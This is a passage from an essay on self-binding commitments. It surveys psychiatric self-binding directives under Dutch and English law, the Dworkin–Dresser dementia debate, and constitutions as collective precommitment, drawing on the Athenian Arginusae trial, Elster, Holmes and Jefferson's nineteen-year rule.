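Courts generally avoid the problem by declining to enforce promises that people make to themselves. Schelling pointed out that in America he could not authorise a health farm to keep him until he had lost weight, because the staff would have to let him go as soon as he asked. He could imagine the state enforcing such vows, with an inspector to find out why a confined person was screaming, but he also saw dangers. A man who has forsworn tobacco may learn that he is dying and might as well smoke. Employers, judges or spouses may demand a "voluntary" vow as a condition of something else. Schelling called for cautious experiments and thought that the psychiatric version, in which a patient authorises her own future detention, was in some ways the purest example of the subject.

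Lawmakers have had to deal with that version in the form of *self-binding directives*, documents in which patients ask clinicians to treat them against their will during a future episode of illness. The usual example is bipolar disorder, in which periods of good health alternate with depression and with mania, a state of high energy and often reckless confidence. In severe episodes, patients often lose the ability to make decisions about treatment, and regain it when they recover. They may know the danger from several earlier episodes, whereas Ulysses knew of it only from Circe's warning.

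The Netherlands has had legal provisions for such directives since 2008 and updated them in 2020, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. The directives now come under the compulsory mental health care act, the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), which permits compulsory care only as a last resort. According to a patient leaflet from GGZ Oost Brabant, a Dutch provider, the patient must be at least sixteen and must draw up the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. An independent expert must also confirm that she understands its meaning and possible consequences.

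*Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) lists what a self-binding directive must state: the conditions for compulsory treatment, the care the person wants, how long the treatment may last, how long the directive remains valid, and a contact person. Someone might write, for example, that she should go to hospital for up to three weeks if she goes three nights without sleep and has a spending spree.

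When those signs appear and she refuses help, her clinicians cannot act on the directive until a second, independent psychiatrist has reviewed the case and a judge has authorised the treatment. This can take more than four weeks, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three countries by Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023). By then she may have done everything she signed the directive to prevent. Van Melle and colleagues report that few Dutch patients complete a directive and that compulsory care is rarely based on one.

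A competent patient can reconsider her self-binding directive, but she cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, treats this as one of two features that distinguish such a directive from an ordinary psychiatric advance directive. The other is that the patient can agree in advance to involuntary admission or treatment. Without the limit on revocation, her refusal during an episode would cancel the directive when it was needed.

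England and Wales have no equivalent. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult with capacity can refuse a treatment in advance, and the refusal generally binds doctors if she later loses capacity. She cannot demand treatment in advance. If she requests it in writing, those who later decide for her must consider the request but need not follow it.

Compulsory admission comes under a different statute, the Mental Health Act 1983. Two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a social worker, must all agree that detention is necessary and lawful, based on the seriousness of her mental disorder and the risk to her or to others. They do not have to find that she has lost capacity, and once she is detained in hospital, doctors can in many cases treat her disorder even if she competently refuses. The Mental Health Act 2025, which comes into force in stages, requires health bodies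 to help people write "advance choice documents" and gives patients' recorded wishes more weight in treatment decisions. It still does not let her commit herself to detention in advance, and she can rewrite the document whenever she has capacity. If she contradicts it in a crisis, the assessors consider both what she wrote and what she says, and apply the ordinary grounds for detention.

English law thus avoids the question of whether the earlier decision has authority. Doctors may detain a patient because she is ill and at risk, whether or not she once asked them to, and her earlier request only helps them judge how ill she is. Dutch law gives the earlier decision more force, but gives more to requests for treatment than to refusals. Gloeckler and colleagues explain that Dutch doctors may override a refusal of treatment in a psychiatric patient's advance directive if she poses a serious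 risk of harm, whereas German doctors may not. If a decision prevailed simply because it was competent, requests and refusals would have equal force. The Dutch rules therefore rest partly on the patient's consent and partly on the belief that treatment will do her good.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

The largest study of patients' own views is a British survey that Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder completed it. One question described a statement that would keep a person's care plan in force even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode, and asked whether this was a good idea. Of the 932, 719 (77 per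 cent) said definitely or probably yes, 120 were undecided and 90 said no.

The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of the participants gave in their own words. Of these, 463 (82 per cent) were in favour. Many gave more than one reason, so the columns below add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Reason | In favour (463) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| My thinking is distorted when I am unwell | 89% | 22% | 12% |
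| My thinking can still be valid when I am unwell | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as getting treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm to rights, respect or autonomy | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Problems with writing or applying the document | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Nearly nine in ten supporters described a loss of judgment, whereas most writers defend these directives by arguing that early treatment prevents disasters. Many supporters described the loss as a definite shift, and some said that they became a different person. They had independently arrived at the asymmetry on which the Ulysses argument depends.

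Opponents denied the asymmetry or thought it irrelevant. One wrote that mania brought happiness and productivity and was a way of moving life forward, but that no psychiatrist would believe it. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Others worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document. One, who had a controlling family, feared what they might do with it.

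The response rate was 5.61 per cent, including carers who filled in a parallel questionnaire, and the respondents were mostly white, female and well educated. They first read that some people thought such a statement was a good idea, which may have encouraged them to agree. People in the middle of a severe episode are also unlikely to fill in a survey. Schelling noticed the same bias in his own writing, which he did only when awake and so never from the point of view of the man who wanted to stay in bed. But 62 per cent of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 per cent had been formally detained, so many of them knew what they were endorsing. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019), found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment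 and with trust in mental health services.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment, although it supports advance planning. If the Committee is right, a patient's refusal during mania counts for as much as her earlier request for treatment, and nobody may enforce the request. Gergel and colleagues answer that most of the patients they heard from think their judgment is impaired during mania. This does not refute the minority who think their manic judgment is sound, but a directive binds only the patient who signs it, so they can decline to sign one, provided that nobody pressures them.

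### What happened when one patient used a directive

In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first case to follow a patient from signing a self-binding plan, through protest, to recovery. "Jessica", a widowed mother in her fifties, had lived with bipolar disorder for decades and had been in hospital four times. She took part in a London project that helped patients write crisis plans with a self-binding clause, designed to work within existing English law. She described how she behaves when manic, including not sleeping, spending a lot of money and inviting strangers into her life, and asked to be admitted if she became psychotic. Her clinicians had postponed an early meeting because she was depressed and seemed unable to imagine recovering.

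When she relapsed, she at first supported the plan. As the mania grew, she rejected it and argued that she had written it while depressed. This was partly true, but the file contained her own note that her depression had lifted, her description of how she behaved when she lost capacity, and a psychiatrist's assessment from the time of writing. Doctors detained her. Almost a year later she was well again and said that they should have followed the plan, though she wanted to add that police should come to her home only if necessary.

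Jessica's approval before and after fits what supporters of self-binding would predict. But this is a single case, which the researchers chose from their own project because it showed the process clearly and she was keen to publicise it. Even in this case, only two of the at least thirteen professionals who dealt with her during the crisis used the plan, both psychiatrists from a team with links to the project.

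Randomised trials of ordinary psychiatric advance directives measure success mainly by how many compulsory admissions the documents prevent. A patient who writes a self-binding directive is asking to be admitted, so by that measure a directive that worked would look like a failure. To test self-binding directives properly, researchers would have to ask patients after they recovered whether the intervention came at the right time and whether they would sign again.

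### What the scholarly dispute is about

The debate among scholars is much older than this evidence. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed fifty articles, only seven of which contained empirical evidence. Thirty-eight mentioned the argument that directives promote the patient's autonomy, and twenty-six mentioned the objection that they diminish it. These counts include mentions by scholars who rejected the argument, so they show how often each argument is discussed, not how many scholars accept it.

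The review suggests that the two camps mean different things by autonomy. One means living by one's considered values and long-term plans, while the other means being able to do what one wants at the moment. Enforcing a directive may increase the first kind and always reduces the second. The critics' most serious point comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that a person cannot use her freedom to sell herself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that made her consent valid.

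A directive is much easier to defend if it applies only after the patient has lost capacity. The review calls such a directive "capacity-sensitive" and argues that it avoids much of Mill's objection, since it does not override a competent refusal. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth oppose directives without this limit for a condition in which the patient is probably still competent when others hold her to the contract. She would then be closer to Parfit's nobleman than to Ulysses. But a capacity-sensitive directive requires someone to recognize when the patient has lost capacity, and eighteen of the fifty articles expressed doubt that clinicians could do so reliably. The limit may also delay help, because a patient who is becoming manic often wants the intervention to happen just before she loses her judgment completely.

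### Dementia, where nobody recovers

A patient with dementia does not regain capacity, so she can never confirm or regret her earlier decision. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up this problem in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She enjoyed paintings and peanut-butter sandwiches, and turned the pages of mysteries without following the plot. The student thought her one of the happiest people he had met. Dworkin supposes that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

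Dworkin would honour the document. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as the pleasure of a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life as a whole good or bad. A person may care deeply about not ending her life in dependence, and Dworkin thinks she still has this interest after she has forgotten it. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so in his view her present wishes cannot cancel her earlier decision.

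Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who had already written one of the early legal analyses of psychiatric Ulysses contracts, argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that Margo should get the antibiotics. People who sign such documents may know little about dementia and imagine it as worse than it is, and nobody checks that they are well informed. Many people also live day to day, without an overall plan for their lives that others could protect. If the disease breaks most of the psychological links between the signer and the patient, it is not clear that the signer was deciding about herself. Above all, Dresser thinks that carers owe something to Margo as she is now, who is enjoying her life and has no idea why anyone would let it end.

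Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether ignoring a wish can harm a person who no longer has or understands it. Dworkin thinks it can, as people commonly believe that ignoring the wills of the dead wrongs them. Even if he is right, Margo's case is a poor match for that of Ulysses, because the crew gave Ulysses back his life and freedom, while Margo's carers would be taking away a life she enjoys for the sake of a judgment she will never make again. Better advice before signing might answer Dresser's doubts about information, but not her point about Margo's present happiness.

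Dutch judges have faced an even harder case than Ahab's, because the patient would not be alive afterwards to say what she thought of the decision. In 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands accepted that a doctor may, under strict conditions, end the life of a patient with advanced dementia on the basis of an earlier written request. In the case before it, the doctor had put a sedative in the patient's coffee, and relatives held her when she moved during the procedure.

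### Safeguards

Dutch and English law reach compulsory psychiatric treatment by different routes, but both use four safeguards that an enforceable Ulysses contract would need.

- *A competent signer.* Dutch law requires an independent check of the patient's capacity when she makes the directive. In England she needs capacity to make a binding advance refusal, and Jessica's psychiatrist recorded an assessment of hers. This protects a patient from plans she makes while depressed or under someone else's influence.
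- *A described trigger.* A Dutch patient states the circumstances in which compulsory care should begin. In England the grounds for detention are in the statute, and a patient's description of her own symptoms can help the assessors recognise them. Without a description fixed in advance, clinicians could treat any disagreement as a symptom.
- *An independent assessor.* The Dutch system uses a second psychiatrist and a judge. The English system uses two doctors and a mental health professional, and a detained patient can ask a tribunal to release her. Someone other than the person who wants to enforce the contract has to hear her objection, in case she has really changed her mind or the situation is not the one she foresaw.
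- *A time limit.* A Dutch directive specifies how long treatment may last and when the directive itself expires. In England, detention for assessment ends after 28 days unless doctors establish grounds for a further period. If the patient has not recovered by then, they need a fresh justification for keeping her, because she agreed to be held through an episode and not for the rest of her life.

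## The case for constitutions as collective self-binding

Patients who write self-binding directives know their illness and rely on doctors and judges to act when it returns. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster argued that a whole electorate can bind itself for similar reasons. He thought that voters in a direct democracy tend to reverse their decisions and want inconsistent things over time. The electorate may therefore bind itself, he argued, as a way of "protecting itself against its own impulsiveness". His examples were central banks that keep politicians from meddling with interest rates, courts with powers of their own, and constitutional clauses that only a supermajority can change.

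The idea is much older than Elster. Defenders of constitutions have long spoken of an appeal from Peter drunk to Peter sober. The phrase adapts a Roman story about King Philip of Macedon, who ruled against a woman while drunk. She said she would appeal to Philip sober, and he reconsidered the case and gave a fairer judgment. The woman only had to wait for Philip to sober up, but a constitution has to supply the sober judgment beforehand, in rules that people wrote when they were calm.

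The economist Friedrich Hayek made the same case. In a passage from *The Constitution of Liberty* quoted by FEE, an American free-market foundation, he wrote that general principles should bind a legislature as general rules bind a judge, so that the legislature does not break them "for the sake of temporary and immediate aims". When state legislatures still chose US senators, Senator Elihu Root opposed a proposal to let voters elect them directly. He argued that the people had bound themselves, like Ulysses, against "the frenzy of the moment".

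### The trial of the generals

The best-known example of such a frenzy comes from ancient Athens. All adult male citizens could attend its Assembly, which decided most questions by a show of hands. In 406 BC, during a long war with Sparta, an Athenian fleet won a battle near the Arginusae islands. A storm then kept the Athenians from rescuing the crews of their wrecked ships.

According to Xenophon's *Hellenica*, six of the eight generals came home and told the Assembly that the storm had made a rescue impossible. Their pilots confirmed this, and the generals had nearly persuaded the people when it grew too dark to count raised hands. The Assembly postponed the decision and asked the Council, which prepared its business, to propose how to try the generals.

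A festival followed at which families gathered. Xenophon claims that Theramenes, who led the accusers, arranged for men in mourning dress to attend the next meeting and pose as relatives of the dead. He also claims that Theramenes' party bribed a councillor named Callixeinus to attack the generals. Callixeinus drafted a motion, which the Council adopted, stating that the people had heard both sides and should vote immediately on all the generals together, with death as the penalty.

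A citizen named Euryptolemus charged Callixeinus with making an illegal proposal. Most of the crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing whatever they wished. When another speaker moved to judge the objectors by the same vote as the generals, the objectors withdrew the charge. Some of the presiding officers then refused to put Callixeinus's proposal to a vote, but all of them except the philosopher Socrates gave in when the crowd threatened to prosecute them as well.

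Euryptolemus asked for separate trials and at least a day for the defence. He warned the Athenians that they might kill an innocent man and that repentance would then be useless. They voted for his proposal, but after an objection they voted again and chose the Council's motion. They condemned all eight generals and executed the six who were in Athens. Xenophon adds that not long afterwards they repented and voted to prosecute the people who had deceived them, including Callixeinus.

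This looks like a lapse. The Athenians normally gave an accused man his own trial. They had even allowed a day's defence to Aristarchus, who had helped to overthrow the democracy and then betrayed a fort to the enemy. They abandoned the practice in anger and later regretted it. They could also have foreseen the danger, because they had done something similar before. Carawan, in *The Trial of the Arginousai Generals and the Dawn of «Judicial Review»*, cites a speech about a group of treasurers, all but one of whom the Athenians executed before evidence of their innocence came to light.

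The story is weaker evidence for particular remedies. The delay between the meetings did harm, since it gave the accusers time to organise. Xenophon, who was no admirer of the democracy, blames a conspiracy, which would mean that a faction captured the Assembly. The later historian Diodorus describes the mourners as real relatives, which would mean that the Assembly was overcome by grief. It is also unclear whether the Athenians' regret was a return to good judgment. *The Political and Criminal Descent of Callixenus* (Hansley, 2020) quotes Diodorus's report that they put Callixeinus in chains without letting him speak in his own defence, much the same wrong they were punishing him for.

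The Athenians' readiness to change their minds could also save lives. In 427 BC, according to Thucydides, they voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a rebel city, and sent a ship with the order. The next day they debated it again, narrowly reversed the decision and sent a second ship, which arrived just in time. If a rule had made decisions hard to reverse, the men of Mytilene would have been killed. The generals needed a different kind of protection, one that applied before they were executed, because the Athenians could not undo the executions afterwards.

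### The safeguards Athens had and the ones it added

Athens already had a procedure in 406 BC that could have saved the generals, the *graphe paranomon*, a prosecution for making an illegal proposal. Euryptolemus began one, and if he had persisted, the proposal would have been suspended until a court ruled on it. The Athenians added other safeguards after they restored their democracy in 403 BC, following defeat by Sparta and a short dictatorship.

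| Safeguard | At the trial in 406 BC | After 403 BC |
|---|---|---|
| The Council prepares the Assembly's business | Existed, but the Council itself proposed the single vote | Continued |
| Prosecution for an illegal proposal | Existed, but threats made the objectors withdraw | Continued, for decrees only |
| Rule that no decree outranks a law | Did not exist | New |
| Separate procedure for making laws | Did not exist | New |
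| Prosecution for an unsuitable law | Did not exist | New |

Historians disagree about whether the Athenians invented the *graphe paranomon* to bind themselves. Hans Julius Wolff argued that the democracy created it between about 427 and 415 BC to contain its own excesses. Carawan thinks its first purpose was to punish politicians who abused their position, and that Athenians came to see it as a check on the Assembly only after the trial. Carawan points out that when the crowd shouted that nobody should thwart the people, nobody replied that the procedure existed to do that. Xenophon may have left such a reply out, but Carawan finds no direct fifth-century evidence that anyone understood the procedure as Wolff did.

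The case for self-binding is stronger after 403 BC. Canevaro, in *Athenian Constitutionalism*, compares the new system to Odysseus at the mast, because the people used their authority to limit what they could do with it later. The Athenians now distinguished laws, which were permanent and general, from decrees, which dealt with particular people and occasions. In Canevaro's reconstruction, parts of which other historians dispute, a new law had to go through these steps:

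1. The Council put lawmaking on the Assembly's agenda.
2. The Assembly voted on whether to allow any proposals, before it considered a particular one.
3. Citizens who wanted a new law published their proposals for a month.
4. The Assembly set a date for the *nomothetai*, the body that enacted laws, to meet, and elected advocates to defend any existing laws that the proposals contradicted.
5. The proposers had to persuade a court to repeal those older laws.
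6. The *nomothetai* voted on the new law.

Even then, anyone could prosecute a proposer who had skipped a step or left a contradictory law in force. Canevaro mentions no supermajority at any stage. The Athenians relied on time, publicity and repeated hearings before different bodies.

More steps would not have saved the generals if a crowd could still frighten anyone who tried to enforce them. In terms of the six premises, Athens failed on execution, because almost nobody was willing to apply the rule against what it was doing. Lanni and Vermeule (2013), in *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens*, judge that the *graphe paranomon* eventually "collapsed into futility". They think choosing officials by lot, rotating them and making them share power worked better, because people had reasons to maintain those arrangements.

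### Which device suits which lapse

A society that wants to protect itself against anger needs different rules from one that fears inflation. Delay is the natural remedy for anger, as in Elster's example of a man who wants to resign in a rage. Kis writes in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* that Waldron thinks delay is also enough, since mass hysteria is brief and a waiting period would leave majority rule intact. But the delay has to last longer than the anger. The generals' accusers used a short postponement to stir up more of it. Sweden requires parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, which gives voters time to calm down and a chance to replace the people who proposed it.

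A second chamber adds delay and makes a different group of people consider the question. It works best if whatever swayed the first chamber is unlikely to sway the second. The Athenian Council should have slowed the Assembly down, but the generals' enemies persuaded the Council first.

Supermajority rules deal with another problem, majorities that shift back and forth. Suppose an assembly of 100 members passes a law by 51 votes to 49. Under majority rule, its opponents can repeal it as soon as two members change sides, but if repeal takes 67 votes, eighteen members must change sides.

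Majorities can even shift when nobody changes sides. Suppose that three equal parties rank a road, a school and a tax cut as follows:

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Road | School | Tax cut |
| B | School | Tax cut | Road |
| C | Tax cut | Road | School |

Parties A and C prefer the road to the school, A and B prefer the school to the tax cut, and B and C prefer the tax cut to the road. Whatever the assembly chooses, two thirds of its members would prefer another option, so it could keep reversing its decisions forever. Requiring three quarters of the votes to reverse a decision would stop this, but it would also keep whichever plan the assembly adopted first, even though that plan is no better than the others. Every member here is calm and consistent, so the rule protects them from a problem with majority voting, not from poor judgment.

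Delay and supermajorities do little against time inconsistency, because a government may have the same reason to break its promise after a month of reflection. Suppose unions and employers agree on wages for the year, expecting prices to rise by 2 per cent. Once they have signed, the government can let prices rise faster. Real wages fall, firms hire more people, and unemployment falls before the election. But unions learn to expect this and demand higher wages in advance, so the country gets higher inflation without the extra jobs. One remedy is to delegate monetary policy to a central bank whose officials do not stand for election.

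Law & Liberty's *The Court and the Fed* notes that commentators use the Ulysses analogy for the independence of both the US Supreme Court and the central bank. It argues that laws whose meaning changes at the government's whim make planning as hard as hyperinflation does. Judges may be able to resist a popular demand to ignore someone's rights, as central bankers can resist a demand for cheap money, because their jobs do not depend on the next election. Both also have to interpret their instructions, whereas Ulysses's crew only had to keep him tied up.

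It can be hard to tell which kind of commitment a government is making. In 1997 Gordon Brown, then Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. The economist John Kay thinks Brown did this to strengthen his own position by changing what other people expected, which makes him more like Schelling's house buyer than like a man who feared his own weakness. Kay considers and rejects a comparison of the chancellor to Ulysses and the Bank's rate-setting committee to his deaf crew. He also cites Elster's later view that politicians rarely legislate to bind themselves.

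Clauses that nobody may amend are the most rigid device, and they are suited only to preventing the gravest abuses. In the earlier example of a woman choosing between two rewards, binding herself made sense only if she was unlikely to have a good reason for taking the forbidden one. A later majority may well have good reasons to change a tax or the size of the army, but it is very unlikely to have a good reason to abolish elections, and the next majority could not easily correct that mistake. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 therefore forbids amendments that would affect the principle of human dignity or the democratic character of the state.

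The Athenians also tried to bind themselves. Schwartzberg (2004), in *Athenian Democracy and Legal Change*, notes that although they regarded their power to change their laws as a mark of democracy, they used entrenchment clauses to make some laws immutable. Thucydides records that in 431 BC they set aside a thousand talents of silver and imposed the death penalty on anyone who proposed spending it, unless an enemy fleet attacked the city. Nineteen years later, after a disastrous defeat in Sicily and the revolt of an important ally, they repealed the penalty and spent the silver. They may have been right to do so, since they had not foreseen such an emergency, but the threat of death had not stopped them from changing the rule.

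### Rules in a constitution and rules for amending it

Elster distinguishes two levels at which a constitution can bind people. The first is the rules it contains, such as a presidential veto or a second chamber. The second is the rules that make the constitution itself hard to amend.

Athenian history shows why someone might want both, since a safeguard against a reckless majority is of little use if the same majority can first vote to remove it. In 411 BC, five years before the trial, the *graphe paranomon* was an obstacle to politicians who wanted to replace the democracy with an oligarchy. Carawan notes that Athens imposed heavy penalties for using this and other legal remedies, which cleared the way for a regime known as the Four Hundred.

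But each level needs its own justification. A country may have good reasons to want a second chamber, but those reasons don't show that abolishing it should require the agreement of three quarters of the country's regions. The amendment rule also protects everything else in the document, including its mistakes. Root, for example, thought the original way of choosing senators kept passing moods from carrying American democracy into ruinous excesses. Americans changed it anyway in 1913, with the support of two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states. The size of the vote alone doesn't show whether the amendment rule had failed to stop a frenzy or had allowed a considered change of mind.

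### Rules that let a crowd act at all

Rousseau thought it absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future, and Holmes quotes him at the head of his essay on precommitment. Holmes answers in part that constitutional rules enable people to act as well as restrain them. Grammar limits how a speaker can order her words, but without it nobody would understand her. Similarly, a crowd cannot decide anything together until it has settled who may vote, how to count the votes and when a decision is final. If people can reopen those questions whenever they lose, they never get to decide about roads or wars. As Kis explains, Holmes therefore thinks that founders help later generations cooperate by making the procedure hard to change.

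The Athenian crowd shouted that the people must be free to do whatever they wished. At an earlier meeting they had reached no decision about the generals because it was too dark to count hands. Now, within one meeting, they voted to try the generals separately and then to judge them all in a single vote. Only a rule about objections and second votes could determine which of these was the people's decision.

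Holmes's argument differs from Elster's, though both support constitutions. In *The Constitution of Risk*, Vermeule lists them as separate theories. One is that constitutions create and empower government by coordinating what people expect, and the other is that they bind majorities. Holmes's argument doesn't depend on anyone being weak, angry or corrupt, because even perfectly rational citizens would disagree and need a settled way to decide.

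Waldron replies that settling a procedure in advance is not, strictly speaking, precommitment. As Kis summarises it, a community that adopts majority voting does not mean to rule out any particular decision, and will accept whatever the vote produces. Ulysses, by contrast, had himself tied up to prevent one particular act. A club that agrees to settle disputes by majority vote has made a rule for later decisions, but has not tried to stop its members from choosing badly.

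Kis agrees that this would be true if all procedures were equally likely to produce good decisions, but denies that they are. People may choose one procedure because it makes certain mistakes less likely. Euryptolemus, for example, wanted separate trials so that the innocent would go free and the guilty would not. A procedure people choose for this reason works partly as a restraint, even if they expect everyone who uses it to be calm. They then have to show that it leads to better decisions, which goes beyond Holmes's point that they need some procedure.

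Elster's argument can justify restrictions on what majorities decide, but only where people can predict a lapse and have a suitable way to prevent it. Holmes's argument applies to every society but supports much less. It gives people a reason to fix the date of elections and to stop the losers from changing the voting rules after a vote. It doesn't help them decide whether to have one chamber or two, or whether judges should be able to strike down laws. A country that decided everything by simple majority, and kept to that rule, would already satisfy it.

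## Whether a constitution binds its makers or other people

A restriction on what majorities decide is self-binding only if the people who impose it must also obey it. Elster compared constitutions to Ulysses's ropes in 1979, though he conceded that it was controversial to say that a society binds "itself". By 2000 he thought he had taken the comparison more seriously than it deserved.

### Why Elster changed his mind

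The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip objected that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others", as Elster recalls in *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000). Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He added that Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, since he put wax in the rowers' ears besides tying himself to the mast.

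This suspicion is plausible because, according to Elster, no part of a society has an inherent claim to represent the general interest. *Ulysses Rebound* quotes his remark that society has "neither an ego nor an id". By contrast, when a woman hands over her car keys, the side of her that plans ahead is acting for her as a whole. The old saying about Peter drunk and Peter sober is likewise about one man, but a senate and the crowd it restrains are different people. The senators have decided for themselves that they are the sober ones, and the crowd may think the same about itself.

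Elster also withdrew one of his examples. In 1979 he had counted periodic elections as self-binding by the voters, since between elections they cannot dismiss a representative they have turned against. In *Ulises revisitado*, the Spanish version of a self-critical essay, he wrote that no electorate had ever bound itself in this way. If voters have lost the power to recall politicians at will, the politicians' motives are a more likely explanation. He had inferred the rule's purpose from its effect, but a rule may restrain people to their own benefit even if nobody adopted it for that reason.

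The same essay describes a rule from revolutionary France that restrained only the king, who had no part in making it. In July 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and in September he ordered a regiment to march on Paris. The assembly prevailed, and its constitution of 1791 forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission.

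A supermajority rule can do the same thing less openly. Suppose 51 per cent of the delegates to a convention favour strong property rights but expect their opponents to outnumber them soon. They can use their majority to write those rights into the constitution and require 67 per cent of the votes to remove them. They give up nothing they want, but their opponents will not be able to remove the rights with a simple majority.

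Elster found some cases in which constitution-makers bound themselves. In 1989–90 the Hungarian assembly, which was also the country's ordinary parliament, created a constitutional court that could strike down the assembly's own laws. Romania's assembly, which wrote a constitution a year later, kept the power to overrule its constitutional court.

### What the framers wanted

The debates at constitutional conventions give some evidence that most delegates, unlike Ulysses, meant to restrain other people rather than themselves. Elster (1995) notes in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* that the American framers at Philadelphia in 1787 believed they had loftier motives than the people for whom they were legislating. James Madison argued from David Hume's maxim that "every man must be supposed a knave", but Elster thinks Madison himself was disinterested. Alexander Hamilton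 warned that popular passions spread like wildfire. Most delegates in Philadelphia, and in Paris two years later, assumed that such outbursts would seize the masses and spare the elite. They looked for restraint from an upper chamber whose members would be older, richer or further removed from the voters.

Madison once made something like the Ulysses argument. He told the convention that a democratic community might be unsteady and might want checks on its passions, just as a person who knows his own weaknesses may want friends to restrain him. But much of the bargaining was about group interests. The slave states and the trading states struck a compromise, and the small states insisted on an equal vote in the Senate. In Paris, the nobility and clergy wanted each of the three estates to vote as a bloc, which would have let them outvote the commoners of the Third Estate.

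The US Constitution entrenched parts of the bargain that produced it. No amendment may deprive a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, and until 1808 no amendment could change the clause that protected the import of slaves. That clause harmed enslaved people, who had no vote on it.

Interests do not explain everything, however. Elster's *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making* lists framers who acted against their own. Madison preferred direct election of the president, although it would have disadvantaged his own region, the South, because slaves would not have counted. In 1919 the German Social Democrats wrote women's right to vote into the Weimar constitution, knowing it would hurt them at the polls. In 1990 Václav Havel, the Czechoslovak president, insisted on an electoral system that left room for his former Communist enemies. One of his associates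 described this as self-limitation by the winners.

These cases show that Seip was wrong to say "never". But a sacrifice is not the same as a precommitment. The Social Democrats gave up an advantage because they thought women should vote, not to guard against a future lapse of their own.

### Rules that restrain their own authors

Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, distinguishes *reflexive* commitments, in which people bind themselves, from *transitive* ones, in which they bind someone else. A purely transitive commitment is just an exercise of power. Many commitments are mixed. An entrenched rule may be reflexive in one respect and transitive in another, because making the rule hard to change is a different act from imposing the prohibition itself.

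Suppose a religious government wants shops to close on Sundays. It writes a ban on Sunday trading into the constitution, which only a two-thirds vote in the legislature and a referendum can change. The ban restricts shopkeepers, and the government entrenches it only to stop later governments from repealing it. The government has in a sense tied its own hands too, since it would now find the ban hard to repeal, but it has no wish to do so.

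A government might amend the constitution to forbid subsidies to public enterprises because those firms did not believe its threat to let them bear their own losses. The amendment binds the government that made it, since it removes an option that government would otherwise be tempted to use.

Even a rule that its makers adopt to bind themselves will bind only other people if it lasts long enough. When a government adopts a ban on subsidies, it is mainly restraining itself. After an election, the ban restrains its successors, who may never have doubted that they could resist granting subsidies. Sixty years later, it restrains hardly anyone who voted for it.

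### Jefferson's nineteen years

Holmes asks how a government can rest on the consent of the governed if a convention has pre-empted their later consent. Thomas Jefferson thought such a government could not rest on their consent for long. In September 1789 he wrote to Madison from Paris that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use and enjoy it but has no power over it after death. He then tried to calculate when one generation's power ends.

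Jefferson began with an imaginary generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. In their tenth year of adulthood, they may take on a debt that runs for at most 24 more years, since after that someone else would have to pay. Real people are born and die all the time, so a real generation has no final day. Jefferson instead used the date by which most of the adults alive when the nation made the commitment have died. From the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon, he calculated a steady population of 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21, and found that half of these adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years.

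Jefferson applied the figure of 19 years first to the national debt, and then to constitutions and ordinary laws. He wrote that every constitution and law expires after that time, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He foresaw the objection that the living can always repeal a law they dislike, but he thought repeal was no substitute for expiry because factions, bribery and unequal representation often keep a majority from getting its way.

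Jefferson's calculation favors the founders more than it appears to. Someone who turns 21 the day after the vote has to obey for 19 years without having had any say. In his steady population, newcomers make up half of the adults when the term ends, but in a growing one they would be a majority sooner. Longer lives also extend the term. If everyone lived to 81, and the adults were spread evenly between 21 and 81, it would take thirty years for half of them to die.

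Suppose that an assembly in such a population adopts two rules for the next 3,000 years. One forbids digging where the assembly has buried radioactive waste. The other reserves a tenth of all land for the descendants of the assembly's members. Newcomers replace a sixtieth of the adults each year, so the whole adult population is replaced fifty times over the 3,000 years. Even if every adult at the time voted for both rules, the voters would be less than 2 per cent of the people who had to obey them. On Jefferson's principle, both rules lapse after thirty years, so each would need the approval of about a hundred successive generations to last the full period.

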